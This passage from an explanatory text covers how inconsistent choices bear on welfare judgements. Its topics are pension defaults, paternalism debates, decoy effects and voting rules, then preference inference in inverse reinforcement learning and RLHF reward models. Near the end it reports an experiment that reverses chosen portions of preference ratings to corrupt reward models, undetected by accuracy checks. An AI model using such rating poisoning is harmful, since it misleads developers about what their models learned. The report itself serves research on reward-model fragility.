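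Their objection applies even to people who reason well. In the standard example, a cafeteria customer takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. With perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, the customer would still have to decide whether they felt like cake or fruit, and no rule of reasoning determines the answer. If they kept choosing whichever was in front, they would be making no error for a planner to correct.

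Sugden's own proposal, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is to rank only the sets of options people choose from, not the options themselves. By his opportunity criterion, a person is better off when they can choose everything they could before and something else. He addresses his recommendations to citizens rather than to a planner, because each citizen can see that having more options is in their interest, whatever they turn out to want.

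For pensions, Sugden's criterion favours giving employees a plan they didn't have before, provided that they lose nothing else. It doesn't favour either default, because employees can choose the same contribution rates under both. It also counts against locking up people's savings until they retire, because every restriction on withdrawals removes an opportunity. Choi and colleagues cite a model that recommends locking up a large part of people's wealth in this way when some of them are much more present-biased than others. A planner who used the long-run criterion for judging present-biased people could accept that recommendation.

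### Thoma's defence of a partial ranking

Sugden includes Bernheim and Rangel among the purifiers, because they too discard some choices and then rank only the options on which the remaining choices agree. Thoma thinks he is wrong to include them, although she accepts much of his case against the others.

Thoma presents purifiers with a dilemma. If the purified preferences are supposed to be in people's heads already, then everybody whose choices depend on the frame is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what people would want in ideal conditions, they may not reflect what anyone cares about now. Thoma imagines that if she knew all publicly available information, she would have no wish to read or learn, but this has no bearing on whether she should have books today.

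Her solution is to stop assuming that people's interests form a complete ranking. Someone may care about having money now and about being secure in old age without having settled how much each matters. Bernheim similarly suggests that people weigh the things they care about only when they need to decide, and that the weights can change with the circumstances. On this account, there is no inner agent for the planner to consult. If a person prefers one option in every admissible frame, the planner can defer to that judgement. If changing the frame reverses the choice, the person's interests don't determine which option is better, and the planner should leave the pair unranked.

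This seems a good answer to the charge that Bernheim and Rangel rely on an inner agent. It puts them in a similar position to planners who face preference gaps. But their method helps planners least with people whose choices depend on the default, and those are the people for whom the default mainly matters. A person's choices can also agree across frames and still rest on a mistake. If Farah underestimated how long she would live, she might refuse 6 per cent under every default, and the planner would notice the error only by checking her beliefs.

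### Which choice is the error

Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, uses pensions to show why a planner usually can't tell which of two conflicting choices is the error. Many retired people say they wish they had saved more, and economists often conclude that present bias made them save too little when they were young. Oliver replies that retirees may have forgotten what the money was worth to them then, just as they may have failed to imagine old age when they were young. He doubts that even the retirees themselves can say how much saving would have been best for their lives as a whole.

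He is equally sceptical of asking people for their considered opinion. Smokers who say they want to quit may be giving the answer they think the interviewer expects, and may overlook what they enjoy about smoking. The frame can also change what an option is worth. For example, a cake at the front of the counter may seem fresher. An employee might likewise treat a default contribution rate as the company's advice. If so, the advice is inconsistent, because the initial default ranged from 2 to 6 per cent at the firms Choi and colleagues studied.

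Oliver argues less convincingly that people intend some of their inconsistencies, because these run in a consistent direction and he would expect confusion to produce random errors. But in Enke, Graeber and Oprea's experiment on delayed payments, people also made errors in a predictable direction when judging sums that involved no delay and had one correct value. A systematic pattern can therefore come from a mistake, so the planner needs other evidence, such as whether people keep their answers after seeing that they conflict.

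Oliver does accept that some choices are plain errors. If a British shop orders shoes without realising that the manufacturer uses American sizes, the mistake is clear without a theory of true preferences. He sides with Bernheim against Sugden, who denies that policymakers can reliably identify such errors. Oliver would also let governments restrict firms that exploit people's inconsistencies for profit, because that protects people from others rather than from themselves.

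The debate was still open in 2025, when Oliver's article appeared in a special issue on the economist Mario Rizzo's criticisms of paternalism. According to the issue's introduction, by Dold and colleagues, Rizzo thinks that planners lack the knowledge to correct people's biases. They would need to know how strong each person's bias is outside the laboratory, and whether that person already does something to control it, such as seeking advice. A planner who automatically enrols someone with their own savings plan may be correcting a problem that person has already solved.

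In the same issue, Roberto Fumagalli defends the standard conditions partly by arguing that people break them much less often when they have experience, time and a reason to learn. Pension savers partly fit this description, since those who have to opt in raise their contributions over the years. A planner who accepts his argument should give more weight to what employees choose after several years than to what they do in their first month. But most people retire only once, so experience with pension forms may teach them little about how much they will need.

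### Choosing a default anyway

The employer still needs a rule for the unreturned forms. It could set no default and require every new employee to choose a rate. That would show which rates people pick when they pay attention, but some employees would have to choose one even though they can't weigh security in old age against money now.

Some improvements don't depend on who is right about inner choosers. Bernheim, Sunstein and Oliver can all accept correcting a leaflet that misstates the employer's contribution, and telling employees that the default is not a recommendation, if that is true.

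Choi and colleagues suggest a larger change, a system that would automatically carry a worker's contribution rate from one job to the next. A worker who has reached a high rate at one firm often starts again at a low default at the next. For workers who deliberately chose their old rate, the system would replace the new employer's guess with their own decision, which they could still change. The argument is much weaker for workers who never moved off their last employer's default, because their old rate is as poor a guide to what they want as the new default.

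## The decoy: how an extra option changes a choice

A default doesn't change which contribution rates employees can choose, but an employer can also change the menu itself, for example by adding a third pension fund. If employees obey menu independence, adding a fund that nobody picks doesn't affect how they choose between the other two. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* that an option almost nobody wants can change what people choose.

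They asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two numbers. In one question, beer A cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while beer B cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a third beer, which cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. This beer is a decoy for A because A has a higher rating at the same price, whereas B has a higher rating but costs more.

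Students chose the decoys only about 2 per cent of the time. Yet adding a decoy raised the share of students who chose the option it resembled by an average of 9 percentage points across six kinds of product, including cars, restaurants and televisions. Researchers call this the decoy effect or the attraction effect.

The effect was smaller when 93 of the students answered again two weeks later with the decoys removed. They chose the favoured option 53 per cent of the time without its decoy and 56 per cent with it. They switched between the two main options 109 times; 69 of those switches fitted the decoy effect and 40 went the other way. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

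Most models of demand predict the share of people who will choose each option, so they assume regularity, a version of menu independence in which adding an option cannot raise the share of any existing one. If everyone had a fixed ranking, a new option could only take people away from the others. In 1977 the psychologist Duncan Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted, but the decoy experiments contradicted it five years later.

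The related compromise effect comes from adding an extreme option instead of an inferior one. Suppose a shop adds a beer at $3.40 with a rating of 90. Neither A nor B dominates the new beer, but it puts B in the middle on both price and quality, and people tend to choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. A shop might therefore sell more $150 jackets by displaying a $250 jacket next to them.

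### Why an unwanted beer might help

Huber and colleagues placed their decoys in four positions. The table shows the beer version of each, along with the average gain across all products that used that position.

| Decoy for A ($1.80, rated 50) | Price | Rating | Average gain for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quality | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Much lower quality | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Higher price | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
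| Both | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

One explanation is that people judge differences relative to the range of values on the menu. B's rating is 20 points higher than A's, which is the whole range when the ratings run from 50 to 70. A decoy rated 40 widens the range to 30 points, so B's advantage is only two thirds of the range and may seem smaller. By this explanation, a decoy rated 30 should help A more because it widens the range further, but it did not help A more than the decoy rated 40.

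Another explanation is that A is easy to compare with its decoy and hard to compare with B. Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, propose that people look for an option that clearly beats another because this simplifies the decision. That would explain why the decoys rated 40 and 30 worked equally well, since both are obviously worse than A. But the $2.20 beer with a rating of 50 is just as obviously worse, and decoys in that position had the weakest effect, so ease of comparison can't be the whole explanation either.

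A decoy may also give people a reason to cite for their choice, such as "A is better than the other beer at that price". If so, the effect should be stronger when people have to justify their choice to someone else. Reasons don't seem to be necessary for the effect, though, because researchers have also reported it in honeybees, hummingbirds and even slime moulds, which don't give reasons.

Castillo tried to distinguish between explanations of the decoy effect in a laboratory experiment with gambles and real payments. The effect appeared again but was smaller than in earlier studies, and no existing explanation fully accounted for it. He also found a "range effect" that worked against the decoy effect.

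### Numbers, pictures and films

Someone buying a television can look at the screen instead of reading a quality score. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) tested whether decoys still work when people judge an attribute for themselves. In one study, people chose between a 73 per cent chance of $12 and a 28 per cent chance of $33, with or without a decoy offering a 28 per cent chance of $30. Some saw the chances as numbers and others as the shaded part of a wheel. In a second study, people saw the quality of televisions either as a rating or in the sharpness of a picture. The table gives the share of people who chose the option the decoy resembled.

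| | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, chances in numbers | 21% | 37% |
| Gamble, chances on a wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Television, quality as a number | 33% | 57% |
| Television, quality as a picture | 53% | 35% |

The fall in the last row comes from groups of about 60 people. Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with about 4,000 internet users and found no clear sign of a fall. Overall, they found a significant decoy effect in four of the five studies that used only numbers, two of the five that added pictures or words to the numbers, and none of the 27 in which people could see, taste or otherwise experience at least one attribute.

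They also failed to reproduce several well-known demonstrations. *Deviations of rational choice* describes one, in which Simonson and Tversky offered people $6 or a nice pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. When the options also included a plain pen that almost nobody wanted, 46 per cent took the nice one. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce a decoy effect and got a reliable effect only 11 times.

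Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that many of these tests could not have worked. A decoy will have little effect if people already strongly prefer A or B, if they don't notice that the decoy is inferior, or if they differ widely in how much each attribute matters to them. People may also have strong feelings about the decoy itself. In one of Frederick and colleagues' studies, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and adding a diluted grape drink reduced the share choosing normal grape from 53 to 39 per cent, perhaps because the weak drink put them off grape.

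In *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020) then designed a test with films that met all of these conditions, and the effect was almost exactly zero.

Rath and colleagues (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, argue that the failed tests did not meet a further condition. A decoy must be clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. Suppose people have to pick the largest of three rectangles. A is 10 units wide and 5 high, B is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. If width and height are compared separately, the decoy is clearly worse only than A, because it is wider than B. But anyone who judges by area will see that the decoy is smaller than both, so it gives A no special advantage.

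Rath and colleagues designed star-like shapes that made it much easier to tell that the decoy was smaller than A than to tell that it was smaller than B. The decoy effect appeared with these stars but not with rectangles in the same triangular layout.

This is a good explanation for the mixed results with shapes, but it does not fit the gambles shown on wheels. There, the decoy offered $30 on the same wheel as the $33 gamble, and only one of the 204 people who saw it chose it. They evidently noticed it was worse, yet the decoy had no effect. Rath and colleagues also did not retest the films.

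How people compare options may also matter. Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022), in *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, tracked the eye movements of 55 people as they chose between lotteries whose payoffs appeared as coloured bars. On average, a decoy made people less likely to choose the option it resembled. This reversal was weaker among people who compared the lotteries one attribute at a time, which is easier to do with columns of numbers.

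### Bottles of oil and bottles of wine

Some pictures do produce the effect. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023), about 1,500 people imagined buying olive oil and saw photographs of a large, expensive bottle and a small, cheap one. When the picture also showed a partly full large bottle, the share choosing the full large bottle rose from 42.5 to 69.9 per cent. A partly full small bottle similarly raised the share choosing the full small one.

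Brendl and colleagues think these decoys worked because people could see the attributes as amounts. When the pictures differed in qualities such as colour or shape, the effect reversed. But the shaded wheels for the gambles also showed amounts, so visible amounts can't explain why the decoy had no effect there. Brendl and colleagues consider visible amounts neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect.

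The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from supermarket wine. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million purchases in Britain, using prices paid and quality ratings from a wine app. They identified 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other better rated. Preference shifted towards one wine in a pair by only about 1 per cent on days and in shops where it was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale. The shift was smaller among frequent buyers.

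Shops did not choose their wines at random, so some of this shift may reflect differences between their customers. On the other hand, Devine and colleagues inferred what was on the shelves from what people bought that day, so a perfect decoy, which nobody buys, would not appear in their data. They may therefore have underestimated the effect. Even so, the wine results give no reason to expect shifts of 10 or 20 points in ordinary shops. In the laboratory, Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) found that participants kept preferring the option with a decoy until it cost 8 per cent more than its competitor.

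### When the menu is a good reason

Mr. Polite, who refuses an apple only when it's the last one, also changes his choice because of an option he doesn't take. Sen doesn't count this as irrational, because Mr. Polite has the same aim throughout, which is to have an apple without leaving the next guest without one.

Huber and colleagues mention a similar case, a diner who never orders the most expensive main course. She may order the steak only after the restaurant adds lobster at a higher price. An observer can make her choices consistent by describing each dish by its price rank as well as its ingredients. The observer can then also predict that she may order the lobster if the restaurant adds something more expensive.

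A description that predicts well can still be a poor guide to what someone wants. Describing beer A as "a beer that beats another at the same price" would make the students' choices consistent too. But the diner can explain why she avoids the most expensive dish, and would probably stand by the rule if someone pointed it out. A student has no obvious reason to care about owning a beer that beats one left in the shop. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people that their choices between lotteries had broken menu independence, many changed them. A planner can use the same test and accept the new description only if people still endorse what they chose after seeing how the extra option affected their choice.

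Some people might reasonably keep their choice because the decoy taught them something. A student who doesn't know whether a rating of 50 is good for a $1.80 beer learns from the decoy that another beer at that price gets only 40. Sen's guest similarly learns about the host from an offer of cocaine. Such learning could also explain why decoys had less influence on people who buy wine often, since they already know what a given price usually gets them. But if people were learning this way, the decoy rated 30 should have made A look like an even better bargain, and it had no extra effect.

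### Predicting demand from the wrong menu

A planner that ignores decoys can misjudge what people will choose. Suppose a council offers 1,000 households free insulation, and they split evenly when the only options are type A and type B. Last year the council also offered a decoy for A, and 60 per cent chose A, 38 per cent chose B and 2 per cent chose the decoy. If the council drops the decoy this year but orders insulation based on last year's figures, it will order too much of type A and too little of type B.

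The simplest standard model, which Luce proposed in 1959, assumes that the ratio between the shares of any two options is the same on every menu. Many algorithms that learn from people's ratings of pairs make the same assumption. The model predicts that A's share of the two-option menu will be

60 ÷ (60 + 38) = 61 per cent

The council therefore orders A for 612 households and B for 388. But 500 households want B, so 112 of them will have to wait or take A. If the council sees that most households took A, it may conclude that A is the better type and stop offering B.

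A more realistic model can make the error worse. Many models assume that a new option takes most of its customers from the options it resembles, as a second bus company takes more passengers from the first than from the railway. If the council assumes that everyone who chose the decoy will now choose A, it will predict 62 per cent. No model that satisfies regularity can predict less than 60 per cent for A, because under regularity removing an option cannot reduce the share of one that remains. To predict the right share, a model must let A's share depend on whether its decoy is there.

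The pen experiment shows the same error in real choices. Luce's formula, applied to the menu with both pens, predicts that 47 per cent would choose the nice pen over $6, but only 36 per cent did. Frederick and colleagues could not reproduce this result, among others, and the error may usually be much smaller. If a decoy shifted choices by one percentage point, as in the wine data, the council would misjudge only about ten households in 1,000.

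The council could find out by offering some households both types without the decoy. It would then know how much to order, but not which type suits the households that change their minds. At least 10 per cent of households must be ones that choose B without the decoy and A with it. Under the Bernheim and Rangel criterion, the council can't rank the two types for these households unless it has grounds to treat one of the menus as misleading.

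### Added candidates and Arrow's condition

An extra candidate can change the result of an election even if every voter obeys menu independence. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush beat Al Gore in Florida by 537 votes, while Ralph Nader received about 97,000. If Nader had not stood and all his voters had chosen Bush or Gore, Gore would have needed 50.3 per cent of their votes to win the state and the presidency.

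Vote splitting is the opposite of a decoy effect, because the extra candidate hurts the one he most resembles. Nader might also have made Gore more attractive to some voters by comparison, but we can't tell from the result, because nobody observed the same voters choosing without Nader on the ballot.

Economists often discuss such cases under the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which they use for several different conditions, including Luce's fixed ratio and one of the requirements in Arrow's theorem on combining rankings. Arrow's condition applies to the planner's rule rather than to individual choice. It requires that the planner's choice from a menu not depend on people's preferences about options that are not on it.

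Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that Arrow also assumed, without stating it as a separate condition, that the planner obeys menu independence. A voting rule can meet either requirement without the other. Counting each voter's favourite among the candidates who are standing meets Arrow's condition, because opinions of people who aren't standing don't affect the result. But it breaks menu independence, since the winner can change when a losing candidate withdraws. Suppose instead that voters rank everyone who might ever stand, and points based on those rankings decide every election. A withdrawal then never changes the order of the remaining candidates, but how voters rank someone who isn't standing can decide who wins.

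### Letting context count

Peitler and Schlag argue that a planner should relax one of these requirements, because each excludes information that matters. In an example they take from Pearce (2021), a planner chooses between two outcomes for five children. In the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the second, those four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the first outcome. The planner could show how little the extra toy matters to these four by comparing it with an outcome in which one of them dies instead. That outcome is possible but not on the menu, so the planner cannot consider it under Arrow's condition.

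Peitler and Schlag propose two rules that scale each person's utilities from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, then add them up. This scaling settles the weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open. One rule takes the best and worst options from the menu, which keeps Arrow's condition but relaxes menu independence. The other takes them from all the options possible in the setting, so it keeps menu independence and relaxes Arrow's condition instead. Peitler and Schlag prove that each rule is the only one that meets its own set of requirements, and both sets include treating everyone alike and respecting unanimity.

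The two rules rank the children's outcomes differently. If the menu sets the scale, one extra toy counts as much as the fifth child's life, and the first outcome wins by 4 to 1. If the scale includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy hardly counts. The first outcome still scores 4, but the second scores almost 5.

The menu-based rule can also reproduce the decoy effect among people who are perfectly consistent. Suppose Gita and Hugo share a kitchen and have these utilities for two ovens and a decoy:

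| | Oven A | Oven B | A's decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Hugo | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Without the decoy, each person's favourite scores 1 and the other oven scores 0, so A and B tie at 1 each. When the shop adds the decoy, it becomes Hugo's worst option, which widens his range and raises his score for A from 0 to 0.1. A now wins by 1.1 to 1, although both of them like the decoy less than A and neither has changed their mind. Gita and Hugo correspond to price and quality in the beer experiment.

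A planner could defend the result by saying that the decoy shows A is not the worst possible outcome for Hugo, but a shop that wanted to sell A could get the same result by displaying a bad enough oven. The other rule prevents this by counting every possible option, whether or not it is on the menu. But it requires someone to decide which options are possible, and adding the decoy to that list would favour A on every menu. Peitler and Schlag criticise a related method because a planner could use it to justify nearly any decision by choosing which outcomes count as relevant. To avoid the same criticism, a planner who uses their second rule should settle the list before learning what people prefer.

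## Algorithms that infer what people want from inconsistent choices

An algorithm that picks posts for millions of people, or answers their questions, usually has to infer what they want from records of what they did. Its designer assumes a rule that links people's wants to their actions, then finds the wants that make the recorded actions most likely under that rule. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning when the record is a series of actions, such as a driver's movements in traffic.

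### The usual rule

The most common rule makes better actions exponentially more likely. If option i has a utility of uᵢ, the probability that someone chooses it is

P(i) = e^(αuᵢ) ÷ [e^(αu₁) + e^(αu₂) + …]

Here α measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If α is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best. Suppose α is 1 and someone values tea at 2 and coffee at 1. They choose tea with probability e² ÷ (e² + e), or 73 per cent. If someone takes tea 73 times in 100, an algorithm can work backwards from this rule, with α still set to 1, to infer that tea is worth 1 more to them than coffee.

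People who follow this rule make only random mistakes, and fewer of them when more is at stake. Apart from this noise, the rule assumes all five conditions of consistent choice. Each option has a single number, so any two options are either ranked or tied, and preferences cannot run in a circle. Adding cocoa to the menu doesn't change the ratio of tea choices to coffee choices, because the formula is Luce's model with utilities in place of weights. The wording of the menu makes no difference. In the standard version, people discount the future at a constant rate or not at all, so they keep to their plans.

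When someone's choices break one of these conditions, the algorithm has to treat the breach either as noise or as evidence of what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. Under the usual rule, the algorithm infers that this person wants to smoke, and so predicts their behaviour very well.

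### Three readings of one behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an algorithm cannot separate people's errors from their wants using behaviour alone, however much data it has. In their model, an observer sees only a person's behaviour, which a decision procedure produces from a goal. The goal gives each action in each situation a number.

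Suppose Irene takes an umbrella whenever it rains and leaves it at home whenever it's dry. At least three readings fit.

| | Irene's goal | Her decision procedure | What a helper should do when it rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | R: to stay dry and carry nothing she doesn't need | Does whatever serves her goal best | Hand her the umbrella |
| Contrary | −R: the exact opposite | Does whatever serves her goal worst | Hide the umbrella |
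| Reflex | None | Reaches for the umbrella at the sight of rain | Nothing in particular |

The three readings predict the same behaviour in any weather, so watching Irene for longer won't help. Neither will asking her, because her answer is also behaviour, and a contrary Irene who wanted to get wet would say she wanted to stay dry. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

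Any goal fits any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the decision procedure. A helper who knows nothing about the person's decision procedure therefore has no safe option. Whatever the helper does, the result will, under some possible goal, fall short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the goal and the decision procedure. Running the procedure on the goal reproduces the person's behaviour, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The reflex reading is almost that short, because it adds only a goal of zero to the behaviour. The competent reading can be about as short if Irene's goal is to do whatever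 she does. The contrary reading then needs two extra minus signs, one for the goal and one for the procedure.

A sensible account of a real person would describe someone who pursues their goals well in some situations and badly in others. It is probably longer than any of these readings, because it has to include the size of each error. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but do not prove it, since nobody has formally defined a sensible account. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the sensible account is a single character long. But two minus signs add very little length in any ordinary language, so a helper can't use simplicity to decide whether to hand Irene the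 umbrella or hide it.

Yet people routinely judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. The contrary Irene seems absurd to anyone who assumes that people mostly do what serves their goals. The theorem therefore still allows inference, provided that the designer supplies and defends such assumptions. A planner who discards one of an employee's pension choices as a mistake has to do the same.

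General good sense doesn't always reveal what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls her opponent's bet when she could have folded. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her call is rational in either case, though the goals are opposite. An observer could tell which goal she had by finding out whether she based her decision on the cards or on her opponent's manner, but her action alone doesn't show this.

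### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues built assumptions about particular errors into their algorithm. In their example, Alice sets off on foot for lunch at a vegetarian café, but comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. The usual rule can explain this only as noise. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to an identical shop closer to where she started, and if she had wanted the café, she would have walked on.

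Hyperbolic discounting explains both parts of the walk. In this model, a person divides a utility that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures their impatience. Suppose k is 1. A doughnut gives Alice a utility of 6 at once and −4 a step later, while the café gives her 1 at once and 5 a step later.

| | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (nearest doughnut 3 steps away, café 6) | 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70 | 1/7 + 5/8 = 0.77 |
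| At the second shop's door (café 2 steps away) | 6 − 4/2 = 4.00 | 1/3 + 5/4 = 1.58 |
| Without discounting | 2 | 6 |

The algorithm starts with a large set of imaginary walkers who differ in their tastes, impatience, randomness, beliefs about which places are open, and whether they expect to be tempted. It then gives more weight to the walkers whose predicted route matches the real one. If someone takes a long detour that avoids the doughnut shop, the algorithm gives more weight both to walkers who know they would give in and to walkers who were heading for a noodle shop on the same route and didn't know it was closed.

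In one test, the same person went to a doughnut shop twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, while a version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent said she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That margin includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that people reason as the algorithm does. A separate experiment with 120 people gives better evidence. Participants who already had reason to think the walker liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of a walk like Alice's.

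Agreement with human judges suggests that the algorithm shares their assumptions, but it can't establish that either is right, because there was no real walker whose preferences could be checked. Evans and colleagues also treat whatever Alice would choose without discounting as her preference, which amounts to judging present-biased people by the long-run criterion.

### Learning the error from data

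A designer rarely knows which errors a person makes. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a neural network to imitate a person's decision procedure. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One kind was fully rational, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisier versions of these. The algorithm was given 8,000 examples of behaviour, inferred what each person wanted and acted accordingly. The table shows the average share of the maximum reward it earned.

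| How the algorithm modelled people | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed they never err | 67.0% |
| Assumed the usual rule, with random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned their errors from 7,000 examples with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned their errors and goals together, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned their errors and goals together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the person was fully rational, this version predicted 72 per cent of their moves in rearranged grids, and no other version predicted more than 64 per cent. Yet it identified almost nothing about what the person wanted. A designer who checks only whether an algorithm predicts behaviour could easily choose the wrong one.

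Even the successful versions lost some reward by learning their model of the person. Working from a rational person's behaviour, the algorithm earned 98.1 per cent of the reward when it was given an exact model of that person, but 86.9 per cent when it learned the model from examples with known goals. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, at least with the networks they had. Their method also assumes that a person makes the same errors in similar tasks. The Berkeley students were present-biased about work but hardly at all about money, which suggests that the tasks may have to be very similar.

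### When an error is informative

If the designer does know the error, it can reveal more about a person than rational behaviour would. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers with four possible sets of tastes, which differed in how much they valued speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whatever her tastes, so her behaviour tells the algorithm almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if she values speed enough. From the first driver, the algorithm typically gave the true tastes a probability of about 25 per cent, no better than guessing among four. From the second, it gave them about 50 per cent. (Chan and colleagues report these results as log losses of 1.383 and 0.690.)

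The same pattern appeared in 20 small, randomly generated environments. Seven of the eight departures from perfect rationality tested made people's goals easier to infer at one or more strengths. The exception was based on prospect theory.

The advantage disappears if the algorithm has the wrong model of the error. When Chan and colleagues applied the usual rule to people with systematic biases, its conclusions could be worse than those of an algorithm that ignored the behaviour. For example, a walker who can see only four steps ahead goes to a small prize because a larger one is out of sight. An algorithm using the usual rule infers that the small prize is almost as good as the large one. In many cases, though, an algorithm that assumed the right type of error did better than the usual rule, even if it assumed the wrong strength. These results come from simulations in which the researchers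 chose the error themselves.

### Ratings that train language models

Chatbots learn from simpler choices than a walk to lunch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r, so that

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the usual rule for a menu of two, with α set to 1. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

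*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several limits of the formula. It doesn't allow raters to declare a tie, it assumes transitivity, and it gives an answer the same score regardless of the alternative. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70 to 30. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, so the reward model treats the three answers as equally good.

Differences between raters can disappear in a similar way. If six in ten raters always want short answers and the other four always want long ones, the model learns a mild preference for short answers that none of them has. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that researchers can't identify such a mixture of tastes from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of at least three answers.

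### What happens to a preference gap

A rater who can't rank two answers still has to pick one. The standard record, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, contains the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, and doesn't mark arbitrary picks. If many people rated the same pair and picked at random, their choices would cancel out and the answers would get equal scores, so their inability to rank the answers would look like a tie. But if only one person rates the pair, the formula always fits that pick better when the winner's score is further above the loser's. Training therefore pushes the scores apart unless other ratings counteract it.

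Some researchers add a third option, "about the same". According to *Reward Lightning* (2026), which concerns video generation, the standard formula often gives the two items in a tied pair quite different scores, while a formula with a tie outcome keeps the scores close. Statisticians have worked on such formulas since 1960, mainly for contests between well-matched players, and *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that a tie in them means the two options are nearly equal. However, a rater who ticks "about the same" because they are torn between a blunt answer and a kind one is reporting a gap in their preferences, not near-equality.

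*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some idea of how settled raters' preferences are. In this study, 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, where one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. They called the answers about the same in 148 of 821 comparisons. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 comparisons in which they had originally preferred one answer. They preferred the same answer again 74 per cent of the time if they had called it much better, but only 59 per cent if slightly better. The second figure is based on just 29 comparisons.

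The researchers then left out the ties and slight preferences and trained their reward model on the 291 clearest comparisons. It predicted 72.8 per cent of people's choices in comparisons of this kind, about as often as the ten returning raters repeated their own strong preferences. Leaving out uncertain ratings stops the model from learning arbitrary ones, but the figure applies only to cases where people had a clear view, and the chatbot must also answer people who have no clear view.

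Errors in close cases can do more damage than other errors. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on a public set of ratings after reversing some of them. Reversing 10 per cent at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitored accuracy would probably notice nothing. Reversing 16 per cent of the ratings for the smaller model, or 33 per cent for the larger, halved the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. When Wu instead reversed the 30 per cent of pairs with the closest scores, the models lost nearly everything they had learned, but they kept most of it when he reversed the 30 per cent with the widest differences.

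Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal which ones were arbitrary. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 raters picked the better of two answers and then had to justify their choice. Four times per rater, the next page showed the rejected answer and labelled it as their choice. Raters failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Their original choices may not have been arbitrary, though. The page showed only one answer, so raters may have forgotten which they had picked or thought the swap too trivial to mention, and 40 per cent of them showed some awareness of the swaps.

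### Wording and first impressions

A reward model scores texts, so two wordings of the same facts can get different scores. If raters prefer "nine in ten patients survive" to "one in ten patients die", the reward model gives the first a higher score, and a chatbot trained on those scores learns to talk about survival. Readers may have good reason to want the kinder wording. But the score is misleading if a developer takes it as a judgement of the content, such as how harmful a request is.

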